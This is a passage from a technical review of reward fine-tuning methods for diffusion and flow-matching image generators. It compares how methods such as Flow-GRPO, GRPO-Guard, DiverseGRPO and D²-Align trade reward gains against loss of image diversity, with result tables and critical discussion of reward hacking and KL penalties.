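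SQDF's last component is a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples so that training can return to rare images with high rewards. This uses the freedom to train on stored paths that DAG and Nabla-GFlowNet largely leave unused. Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic predictor show what the two additions do:

| Version | Aesthetic score | DreamSim diversity | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
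| SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Without the buffer | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The buffer adds a little diversity and costs a little reward. Stopping slightly earlier might do the same.

The evidence for the whole method is stronger because it includes a sweep of KL strengths, in which SQDF's trade-off curves lay mostly above those of DDPO and DRaFT with KL penalties. SQDF's KL strengths are hard to compare with those in other papers because SQDF averages the KL over all the numbers in the compressed image, as Lee, Chang and colleagues point out in *Reward Score Matching*. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 of these numbers, so the effective β is about 8,000 times smaller than the reported one.

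In a harder test, each method could use only a limited number of aesthetic scores. SQDF trained a stand-in reward model on those scores and tuned the generator on it. SEIKO, an earlier KL-penalised method that also uses reward gradients, did the same. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, used the scores directly.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
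| PPO with KL | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, better version | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, matching version | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

ImageReward was held out, so the negative scores suggest that PPO and SEIKO hacked their rewards as well as losing variety. SQDF largely avoided both problems, even though its stand-in reward was also imperfect.

### Searching first and training afterwards

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) separates finding good images from learning to make them. Its method, DAV, alternates between a search phase and a training phase. At each denoising step of the search, DAV draws several candidates for the next noisy image, estimates their soft Q-values from the predicted images, and samples among them with higher probability for higher values. If the reward has a gradient, DAV can also use it to shift the candidates towards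 higher reward. In the training phase, the model learns to make the paths from the search more probable, which amounts to minimising a forward KL divergence.

The forward KL penalises the model for missing any kind of image the search found, but it does not protect kinds the search missed. The search also starts from the current model, so the reward's weight accumulates over many rounds, as it does with a moving reference. A second version, DAV-KL, therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the original base model.

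Lee, Kim and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor. For DDPO and DRaFT, they used the last checkpoint before over-optimisation. DAS, in the last row, only searches during generation, without training the model.

| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
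| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAV beat DDPO and DRaFT on all three measures. However, DAS, which uses search alone, matched DRaFT's reward with no measured loss of diversity, and it beat DAV-KL on both reward and diversity. Training on the search results avoids a search for every new image but loses some diversity. Searching with the trained DAV model raised the aesthetic score to 9.18 but did not restore the lost diversity, which stayed at 0.53.

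### One loss behind many methods

Lee, Chang and colleagues show that most of these methods do the same thing with different estimates. Their common loss uses the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy picture, which is a rescaled version of the network's noise prediction. The ideal tuned model has

score(xₜ) = score_base(xₜ) + (1/β) ∇V(xₜ)

where V is the soft value of the noisy picture, defined like the soft Q-function above. Nobody can compute ∇V exactly for a real generator. DRaFT, ReFL, SQDF, Nabla-GFlowNet and Adjoint Matching estimate it from the reward's gradient, while DDPO and GRPO estimate it from reward scores alone. The methods also differ in how much weight they give each denoising step and how strongly they resist moving away from the previous update.

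Gradient estimates based on a predicted image vary little from sample to sample but are badly biased at the early steps. Estimates based on the scores of finished images are unbiased but noisy, especially at the late steps. Many of the step weights that developers chose by experiment reduce the influence of the steps where their estimator is least accurate.

*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) introduces VGG-Flow, which trains the difference between the tuned and base velocities to follow the value gradient. This suits the deterministic samplers of flow-matching models. Like Nabla-GFlowNet, VGG-Flow estimates the value gradient from the reward of a predicted image and adds a small network to correct the error. On Stable Diffusion 3, the paper reports faster reward gains, more diversity and closer agreement with the base model than other methods achieved.

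Both estimates would be unbiased with an exact correction, but Lee, Chang and colleagues found that the learned corrections are negligible in practice, so the bias remains. Without its correction, Nabla-GFlowNet makes the same kind of estimate as SQDF, by taking one denoising step, predicting the finished image and differentiating its reward. The two methods then differ mainly in their step weights and in Nabla-GFlowNet's extra restraint on each update. This weakens the claim that Nabla-GFlowNet keeps variety because it satisfies a balance condition, since satisfying that condition depends on the correction.

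Lee, Chang and colleagues then replaced the biased estimates with the reward gradient at the finished image and gave the early steps more weight. Reward rose much faster, with competitive divergence from the base model. For methods that use only reward scores, they used more of the sampling budget on the steps that matter for each reward, and reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with about a fifth of the estimated training compute of TempFlow-GRPO. Divergence is a poor measure of variety, so these results don't show whether weighting the early steps more also speeds up collapse. Lee, Chang and colleagues say that the redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking.

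### Matching shares within a group

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating a value function. Their method, Uni-TMPO, generates a group of images for one prompt, standardises the rewards as GRPO does, and turns them into target shares:

qᵢ = exp(b·r̃ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(b·r̃ⱼ)

Here r̃ᵢ is the standardised reward and b sets how strongly the target is weighted towards high rewards. At b = 1, rewards of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26 give target shares of 4%, 10%, 25% and 61%. The program computes the model's shares pᵢ in the same way from the log-probabilities of the four denoising paths, and training minimises the forward KL from q to p. The update for each path is proportional to qᵢ − pᵢ, so in principle the updates stop when the shares match, whereas GRPO keeps raising the probability of the best image.

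Standardising rewards causes the same problem here as in GRPO, because near ties in reward can produce target shares as uneven as those from large gaps. Ma and colleagues also note that a kind of image must appear in the group before it can gain probability.

Another problem is that pᵢ doesn't reflect how often the model makes a given kind of image. Each random denoising step adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance, so the log-probability of a freshly generated path depends only on the size of its random draws. If the model makes a night scene once in a hundred tries, that scene's path can have the same log-probability as a day scene's. Averaged over many groups, the pᵢ term drops out of the first update on fresh samples. This leaves an ordinary policy gradient with qᵢ as the reward, which has no mechanism for stopping at the target shares.

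The results are nevertheless good. Ma and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with LoRA and measured diversity as the average cosine distance between DINOv2 features.

| Trained reward and measure | Base model | Flow-GRPO | DAG-DB | GARDO | Uni-TMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.647 | 0.946 | 0.889 | 0.926 | 0.954 |
| Diversity | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.237 | 0.235 | 0.248 |
| Text accuracy | 0.591 | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.934 | 0.951 |
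| Diversity | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.231 | 0.235 |
| PickScore | 22.60 | 24.23 | 23.69 | 23.98 | 24.30 |
| Diversity | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.209 | 0.258 |

Uni-TMPO had the highest trained reward and the highest diversity on all three tasks. But Flow-GRPO lost only 1% to 6% of the base model's diversity, so there was little collapse to prevent. Some of Uni-TMPO's advantage comes from how it builds its groups. It splits denoising paths at early steps when training starts, to explore compositions, and moves the splits to later steps as training continues. With the same loss, this schedule gave higher reward and diversity than the random schedule from TreeGRPO, another method that splits paths.

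### Dividing the reward by density

Ordinary policy gradients reinforce a common kind of image more than an equally good rare one. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, cancel this advantage by dividing each reward by the local density of the group:

r̃ᵢ = Rᵢ / ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp( −‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² / 2h² )

Here yᵢ is the image's feature vector and h sets how close two images must be to count as neighbours. In a group of nine identical images of a harbour and one very different image of a cliff, all with reward 1, each harbour image has density 9 and the cliff image has density 1. Each harbour image therefore gets a reward of 1/9, and the nine together get as much as the cliff image. With exact densities, the only stable outcome is for the model to generate each image with probability proportional to its reward R, which is the goal of a GFlowNet.

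The method, DARS, came close to this goal in a navigation task with four equally good destinations. GRPO ended at only one of them. DARS reached each one 24% to 25% of the time, give or take a percentage point, while a GFlowNet reached each one 19% to 32% of the time.

The image experiments do not tune an image generator. As in Yun and colleagues' work, a small language model learns to rewrite prompts for a frozen generator, here Stable Diffusion 1.4. These results are for the language model Qwen3-0.6B on everyday captions, with a reward that combines aesthetics and prompt matching:

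| Method | Vendi score, images | Vendi score, prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 8.60 | – | 0.27 |
| CADS, original prompts | 12.93 | – | 0.26 |
| GRPO | 8.76 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| DARS | 13.04 | 1.43 | 0.24 |

The prompt writer trained with GRPO collapsed to practically one rewrite per prompt, but the images stayed as varied as before because the frozen generator turned different starting noises into different pictures. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well DARS would prevent collapse in the generator itself. CADS, which needs no training, produced nearly the same variety with better prompt matching.

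When the reward depended only on whether the CLIP score exceeded 0.2, DARS raised the Vendi score for images to 20.13, but the average CLIP score fell to 0.22. A pass-or-fail reward is the same for an image that barely matches the prompt as for one that matches it well, so some of the extra variety probably came from images that matched the prompt less closely.

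## Group-relative training of flow-matching generators

Most recent work on reward tuning applies GRPO to flow-matching generators and relies on a KL penalty and clipped updates to keep the model from changing too much. Many reinforcement learning methods also add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the model's actions. In a flow-matching model, the noise the sampler adds at each step affects how well these safeguards work.

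### Adding noise without changing the distribution

A flow-matching sampler normally follows its velocity exactly, so each starting noise leads to a single image. GRPO needs a probability for each denoising step, which takes a lot of computation for such a sampler, and more variation between attempts than the starting noise provides. Flow-GRPO, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, therefore adds fresh noise at every step and removes some of the old noise to compensate.

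Time t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the image, and the velocity v points from the image towards the noise. The ordinary sampler takes a step of length h by subtracting hv. Flow-GRPO's sampler computes

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − hv − (hσₜ² / 2t) ε̂ + σₜ√h · z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise, σₜ sets its strength, and ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise already in the picture. At t = 0.5, for example, that noise has variance 0.25. Leaving aside the ordinary denoising, a step of length 0.1 at Flow-GRPO's usual setting lowers the variance to 0.203 and then adds 0.049, for a total of 0.252. The two changes cancel exactly as the steps become very short.

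The noisy images therefore have the same marginal distribution at each time t as under the deterministic sampler, but a given starting noise can now lead to many final images.

This guarantee covers the base model. The formula for ε̂ assumes that v comes from a properly trained flow-matching model, and reward tuning changes v. The random and deterministic samplers may then produce different distributions. This matters because Flow-GRPO trains with the random sampler but generates its final images with the deterministic one. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' memoryless schedule avoids the mismatch, but its noise has about four times the variance of Flow-GRPO's.

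The noise strength is σₜ = a√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7 in the main experiments. At a = 0.1, the images in a group varied too little and reward rose slowly. Raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 did not help further, and larger values ruined the images and left no reward to learn from. One value of a may not suit every step. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) completed the image deterministically from each noisy image and compared the rewards before and after each random step. Nearly all the late steps lowered the reward, which suggests they added too much noise. The method sets a separate noise level for each step.

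Flow-GRPO generates its training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster. These images have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only uses how good each image is relative to the others in its group.

### Results with and without the KL penalty

Flow-GRPO subtracts β times the KL penalty from the clipped objective at every denoising step, outside the advantage. The penalty is a squared difference between the tuned and base velocities, multiplied by

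(h/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · (1 − t)/t

The noise level a therefore affects the penalty as well as exploration. Lowering a from 0.7 to 0.1 makes the penalty 32 times as strong at the same β.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore, with 24 images per group. They set β to 0.04 for the first two and 0.01 for PickScore. The GenEval reward gives partial credit, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75. The last two columns of the table show held-out scores on a separate set of prompts. DeQA measures visible distortion. The base model scores 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

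| Trained reward | Base model's score | KL penalty | Score after training | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

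On the two rule-based rewards, the penalty prevented a severe loss of quality and barely reduced the final reward. Without the penalty, both held-out scores still rose on PickScore, but the images converged on one style.

Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents this collapse, but they support the claim only with example images and don't measure variety. Liu, Li and colleagues measured it for the same generator and reward in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* and found that the penalty had only a small effect. The two groups may have used different penalty strengths. Until someone measures variety across a range of β, the claim that the penalty prevents collapse has little support.

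### Why clipping fails

GRPO clips ρ, the ratio of a denoising step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the previous ones. Raising ρ above 1 + ε does not improve the objective when the advantage A is positive, and neither does lowering ρ below 1 − ε when A is negative.

*GRPO-Guard* reports that in Flow-GRPO no ratio ever exceeded the upper limit, while many fell below the lower limit at the last step. Training could therefore reinforce high-scoring images without restraint. The explanation starts from the Gaussian form of each denoising step. An update moves the Gaussian's mean, and if δ is the size of that move in standard deviations of the injected noise, then

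log ρ = −δz − δ²/2

where z is a standard Gaussian draw. The second term is always negative, so most ratios are below 1.

This bias alone would not disable the upper limit, because occasional large ratios keep the exact average of ρ at 1. But Flow-GRPO's published code averages log-probabilities over the 65,536 numbers in a compressed image instead of summing them, which divides log ρ by 65,536 and removes the large ratios. With Flow-GRPO's clip range of ε = 0.0001, the upper limit is at least 3.6 standard deviations above the average ratio, whatever the value of δ, so at most about one ratio in 7,000 can reach it.

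Clipping is also uneven across the denoising steps. The injected noise is weakest near the end, so the same shift in the mean gives a larger δ there and triggers the lower limit more often. Clipping rarely happens at the noisy steps, which determine the composition.

GRPO-Guard replaces log ρ with σₜ√h · (log ρ + δ²/2), where h is the step length. The new term averages zero and varies less between steps. GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by h. Together, these changes reduce the ratio of the largest gradients to the smallest from about 20 to about 2.5.

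On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with no KL penalty in either method, text accuracy reached 0.93 with GRPO-Guard and 0.94 with Flow-GRPO. The average of three held-out quality scores, with the base model set to 1, was 0.99 for GRPO-Guard and 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. After training on GenEval, the averages were 0.89 and 0.84, so much of the quality loss remained with GRPO-Guard. Adding GRPO-Guard to DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev raised the average after GenEval training from 0.88 to 1.02.

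*GRPO-Guard* also tested TempFlow-GRPO's step weighting, which gives the noisy steps more influence than Flow-GRPO does. Reward rose faster, but the held-out scores began to fall much earlier, so reward hacking was faster too.

The only evidence on variety is sample images. After PickScore training, the model trained with Flow-GRPO generated nearly the same face from different starting noises, while the one trained with GRPO-Guard generated different faces. Better clipping can slow a collapse, but it doesn't change which image the reward model scores highest, and the GRPO-Guard paper acknowledges that its method cannot correct the reward model's errors.

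### Why policy entropy stays constant

Entropy is a common measure of how varied a language model's choices are. It falls as the model becomes more certain of its next word, and an entropy bonus can slow this fall. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) shows that the equivalent measure for a flow-matching model, the entropy of its denoising steps, cannot detect diversity collapse.

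Each random step is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of σₜ√h. Training changes its mean, but the noise schedule determines its spread. For an image with d numbers, the entropy of the step is

(d/2) log( 2πe σₜ² h )

which contains nothing that training can change. The entropy of a whole path is the entropy of the starting noise plus the entropies of all the steps, so it is constant too.

Images can converge while path entropy stays the same. Suppose a coin toss stands in for the starting noise. In the base model, heads leads to a day scene and tails to a night scene. In a collapsed model, both lead to a day scene. The path includes the coin toss, so it has one bit of entropy in either model, but the entropy of the image falls from one bit to zero. Path entropy is the entropy of the image plus the entropy of the route given the image, so a gain in the second can offset a loss in the first.

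Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to policy gradients being mode-seeking. They write the objective as minus the reverse KL from the tuned model to a target that favours high advantages, plus the reverse KL from the tuned model to the previous one. They call the second term a regulariser, but because its sign is positive, the term increases the objective as the tuned model moves away from the previous one. The two terms sum to the average advantage minus a constant, so the argument restates the result that maximising reward concentrates the model on its best image.

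### Rewarding visible variation

Tan and colleagues propose measuring each step's randomness by its visible effect. They decode the noisy picture xₜ₋ₕ and the mean m of the Gaussian it came from, pass both through an image encoder φ, and compare the resulting features. Apart from a constant, their perceptual entropy is the average over steps of

‖φ(xₜ₋ₕ) − φ(m)‖² / (2σₜ²h)

It is large when the injected noise changes content in the picture that the encoder represents, and small when it changes only details the encoder discards.

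The first remedy, the Perceptual Entropy Constraint (Perc-EC), adds λ times this quantity to each image's reward. The Perceptual VAE Constraint (Perc-VC) is meant to keep the distribution in feature space close to the one in the compressed image space. For freshly generated images, it changes the numerator of the bonus to

‖φ(xₜ₋ₕ) − φ(m)‖² − ‖xₜ₋ₕ − m‖²

so an image gets less credit if its features moved only because the random draw was unusually large. Both methods add the bonus to the reward before GRPO standardises it within the group. Training on the perceptual term as a separate loss was unstable.

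Neither bonus compares an image with the rest of its group. In principle, a group of near copies could receive as large a bonus as a varied group if the noise moved their features equally far. DRIFT and GARDO measure variety more directly, using distances between images.

In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and used PickScore's own encoder for φ. They then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and measured diversity in the DINO and CLIP feature spaces. The KL run used β = 0.001.

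| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO distance | Vendi score, DINO | Vendi score, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.233 | 1.289 | 0.61 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 1.362 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 1.74 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 0.66 | 4.10 | 2.71 |
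| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 0.78 | 6.41 | 6.73 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.489 | 0.61 | 3.61 | 2.17 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.10 | 0.240 | 1.335 | 0.73 | 5.44 | 7.33 |

As the theory predicts, the ordinary entropy bonus did not preserve variety. The KL run had 41% of plain Flow-GRPO's gain in PickScore and 56% of its loss in DINO distance, so an early checkpoint of plain Flow-GRPO might have been just as good. Perc-VC at λ = 0.03 had the same DINO distance as the KL run and a higher PickScore than plain Flow-GRPO. Perc-EC at λ = 0.05 had 82% of plain Flow-GRPO's gain in PickScore and a quarter of its loss in DINO distance.

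Their comparison also includes Clip-Higher, a remedy from language models that raises the upper clip limit so that rare outputs can gain probability faster. It left DINO distance almost unchanged, at 0.55. This fits GRPO-Guard's account of clipping, since raising the upper limit should make little difference if ratios never reach it.

At λ = 0.10, some of the measured variety depends on the choice of encoder. Perc-VC nearly tripled the base model's Vendi score in CLIP's feature space, but raised it by only 6% in DINO's. PickScore is built on CLIP. When Tan and colleagues used DINO as the encoder for the bonus, the Vendi score fell to 3.94 in CLIP's space and rose to 6.88 in DINO's.

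In an ablation, Perc-EC kept more than half of its improvement in DINO distance over Flow-GRPO when ordinary entropy replaced perceptual entropy in the reward, which also complicates the explanation. The distance was 0.54 for Flow-GRPO, 0.61 with ordinary entropy and 0.66 for the full method. On fresh samples, ordinary entropy rewards only the size of the random draws, so it may have helped by adding noise to the advantages and weakening the push towards the top-scoring image.

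The perceptual bonus adds only 1% to 3% to the time per training iteration. It also preserved variety when Tan and colleagues used DDPO instead of GRPO. In that test, an ordinary entropy bonus failed to stop the decline in variety at a weight of 0.05 and destabilised training at 0.10.

### Larger rewards for rare clusters

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, reward variety by grouping similar images and paying more for the rarer groups. They treat a generator's output for one prompt as a mixture of kinds of image, with shares wₖ and average rewards r̄ₖ. In their model of training, the shares change according to

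dwₖ/dt = wₖ ( r̄ₖ − r̄ )

where r̄ is the average reward over all images. The ratio between two shares grows exponentially with the gap between their rewards, so even a small gap eventually leaves one kind. Two kinds with equal rewards would keep their ratio, unlike under the plain policy gradient.

To find the kinds in a group of images, DiverseGRPO measures the DreamSim distance dᵢⱼ between every pair and converts it to a similarity, exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2s²), where s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of the normalised similarity table, then divides the images into clusters. If the prompt has N images and nₖ of them are in an image's cluster, that image's total reward is its quality score plus

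0.7 · √(N / nₖ)

If a group of 24 lighthouse pictures has 18 harbours and six cliffs, each harbour receives a bonus of 0.81 and each cliff 1.40. Training stops favouring either kind when their average rewards, including the bonus, are equal. If harbours score 0.1 higher on quality, this happens at 55% harbours and 45% cliffs. The bonus keeps growing as a kind becomes rarer, so it strongly counteracts the loss of that kind, provided the group still contains an example of it.

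DiverseGRPO adds the bonus before standardising the rewards, whereas DRIFT standardises its bonus separately. In DiverseGRPO, dividing by the standard deviation therefore can't make a tiny quality gap outweigh the bonus. The bonus is more likely to outweigh differences in quality. Liu, Huang and colleagues report typical PickScores near 0.88, and differences within a group are probably a few hundredths, so a bonus gap of 0.59 would determine nearly every advantage unless the program rescales one of the terms.

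With clustering, a single broken image can form its own cluster and receive the largest bonus in the group. If the program always divides a group into the same number of clusters, it will also split a collapsed group by trivial differences and reward those differences.

The method's other component concentrates the penalty for leaving the base model on the early denoising steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated images that shared their denoising path up to a given step and measured how much they still differed. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The ordinary KL penalty is weakest in these early steps because it divides by the variance of the injected noise. DiverseGRPO removes this division and penalises half the squared distance between the tuned and base models' mean predictions. It applies the penalty only to the first four training steps.

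The KL penalty weights a given difference in velocity nearly four times as heavily at t = 0.7 as at t = 0.9, while DiverseGRPO weights both equally. Training uses ten steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and six on FLUX.1-dev, so the penalty covers two-thirds of the process on FLUX.

Each pair of figures in the table gives Flow-GRPO's result first and DiverseGRPO's second. FID measures the distance from the base model's images, so lower is better.

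| Generator and trained reward | DreamSim diversity | FID | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128, 0.152 | 56.2, 43.1 | 1.37, 1.40 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138, 0.158 | 68.7, 62.5 | 1.35, 1.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163, 0.185 | 34.0, 29.8 | 1.30, 1.32 |

Diversity was 14% to 19% higher, and the held-out ImageReward score rose slightly. In an ablation, the early-step penalty alone improved diversity, and adding the cluster bonus improved it further.

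Liu, Huang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the Flow-GRPO runs because it slowed the gains in quality so much that they could not compare the two trade-off curves. The experiments therefore show an improvement over GRPO without a KL penalty, not over GRPO with a well-tuned uniform one. DreamSim also supplied the distances for the bonus. Without a figure for the base model's diversity, one can't calculate how much of it remained after training.

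### Sameness across different prompts

Reward tuning can also make images for different prompts look alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. A tuned model may give everyone the same face, or produce a glossy, brightly lit image when the prompt asks for dim light. They classify this as a form of reward hacking because the model fits the reward model's preferences but follows the prompt less closely.

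Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four properties:

- **Identity:** the average similarity between face features, where lower is better.
- **Style:** the range of real paintings that are nearest neighbours of the generated ones, relative to the range for a held-out set of real paintings.
- **Layout:** one minus the average overlap between objects' positions in images for the same prompt.
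- **Tone:** the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

Most prompts explicitly ask for the variety, for example by naming an art movement or a person's age. Only the layout score compares images made from the same prompt. The other scores mainly measure whether a model can still follow varied instructions, so a model could do well on them and still make the same picture every time it gets the same prompt.

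Chen and colleagues' training method, D²-Align, corrects the reward instead of penalising the generator. HPSv2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between its features and the prompt's features. It tends to overrate glossy images, and adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. D²-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector b. With e as the prompt's features, it computes

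e₊ = normalise(e + b), e₋ = normalise(e − b)

and scores the image against e₋ + 1.5(e₊ − e₋). For a small b at right angles to e, this is approximately e + 2b. The program first freezes the generator and trains b for 3,000 steps, then freezes b and trains the generator for 20. The generator's training uses the gradient of the corrected reward, not GRPO.

The first stage sets b to raise the corrected score of the base model's own images. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as removing the reward model's bias. A simpler reading is also consistent with the formula: b points towards features common to the base model's images, and the corrected reward is higher when the generator keeps them. D²-Align may therefore work partly as a mild penalty for moving away from the base model.

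The table shows results on FLUX.1-dev. SRPO is the version of Shen and colleagues' method that subtracts an image's match to an unwanted description.

| Method | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
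| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP as a second reward | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.343 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of the base model's style coverage, while D²-Align was at least as varied as the base model on every measure. This comparison is uneven because D²-Align achieved only 58% of Flow-GRPO's gain in HPSv2.1. The run with CLIP as a second reward is a fairer comparison because it has the same HPSv2.1 score as D²-Align, and D²-Align is still better on all four measures. Even so, adding a second reward for matching the prompt recovered much of the lost variety without any special method.

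Twenty evaluators compared the base model, DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO, SRPO and D²-Align on sets of DivGenBench images. They chose D²-Align as best for tone in 34% of cases, the base model in 27% and Flow-GRPO in 8%. For style, the shares were 37%, 18% and 9%. People can therefore see the loss of breadth that the automatic scores measure.

### Video models

Much less evidence exists for video. Liu, Liu and colleagues left video to future work, noting that a video reward would have to balance realism, smoothness and coherence, and that generating video for training takes far more resources. In their survey, Liu, He and Li describe Euphonium, which adds the gradient of a step-by-step reward to the sampler and made video training converge 1.66 times as fast. Convergence speed does not measure how different the resulting videos are from one another.

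*AutoRefiner* reported a loss of variety in reward-trained video generators, and Tan and colleagues tracked such a loss during training. They tuned Wan2.1, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, on a video version of PickScore, using 96 GPUs. With Flow-GRPO, the variance of perceptual features within each group of videos fell as reward rose, and an ordinary entropy bonus did not prevent this. Perc-EC kept the variance high and reached a high reward.

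The test covers one small generator and one reward. Variance in perceptual features also may not reflect variety of movement, because a model could vary how its videos look while every subject moves the same way. Ye and colleagues ran much larger experiments with DDRL in which voters chose the videos they preferred, but these votes don't show how much the videos for a single prompt differed.

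## How much variety each method keeps and what it costs in reward

Variety usually falls as reward rises, so a diversity score is hard to interpret without the corresponding reward. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a strong fixed penalty preserves diversity but slows the gain in reward. A lower learning rate could easily do the same.

### Comparing at equal reward

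Comparing methods at the same training step can make a slower one look better at preserving diversity. Suppose two methods lose the same amount of diversity for each unit of reward they gain, but one learns five times as fast. After 1,000 steps, the fast method has made its full gain in reward and kept 50% of the base model's diversity. The slow one has made a fifth of that gain and, if diversity falls in proportion, kept 90%. The fast method's checkpoint from step 200 has the same reward and diversity as the slow method's from step 1,000.

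*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that generates pairs of images from the same starting noise, with a little added randomness so that details differ. It then trains the velocity at every step to shift towards the better image. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image matched the prompt. The method reached a given level of this reward 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, or five times as fast when Flow-GRPO trained on ten-step samples. At equal reward, however, the two methods had lost about the same amount of diversity.

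McAllister and colleagues turned off the KL penalty and classifier-free guidance because they can hide differences between training methods. They also tried many settings for Flow-GRPO, found the official defaults close to the best, and reproduced its published PickScore result. Without such checks, a new method can look better only because the old one was badly tuned. Variety fell fastest with PickScore as the reward and slowest with the vision-language reward.

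One can compare diversity at equal reward or reward at equal diversity, and Neupane and colleagues did both for iADD. Each comparison covers only one point on the trade-off curves, and these can cross, so the method that keeps more variety at a modest reward may keep less at a high one. Comparing whole curves, like those of Jena and colleagues, avoids this problem, provided that each method gets a similar number of attempts. A method tried with eight settings has an advantage over a baseline tried with one, because even if all eight are equally good and their results differ only by chance, the best will on average be 1.4 standard deviations above a typical one.

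Models with equal reward can still differ in quality. Flow-GRPO's images drifted in style during long training and sometimes developed grid patterns, which the combined reward apparently penalised only weakly. A held-out reward or human votes would help detect such faults.

The share of diversity a method keeps also depends on whether the base model uses guidance. Guidance reduces variety, so a tuned model's share is larger when measured against the guided base model than against the unguided one.

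### Seven methods under one protocol

In the revised version of *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues tested DRIFT and six other training methods the same way. They generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts, using the same random seeds for every model. Each cell below gives the share of the base model's DreamSim diversity that remained, followed by the reward used in training, rescaled from 0 to 1.

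| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100%, 0.27 | 100%, 0.30 | 100%, 0.17 | 100%, 0.23 |
| DDPO | 53%, 0.59 | 57%, 0.54 | – | – |
| GRPO | 51%, 0.59 | 57%, 0.54 | 58%, 0.74 | 60%, 0.77 |
| GRPO with KL | 56%, 0.55 | 58%, 0.60 | 62%, 0.74 | 62%, 0.79 |
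| Nabla-GFlowNet | 56%, 0.56 | 61%, 0.60 | 61%, 0.71 | 62%, 0.73 |
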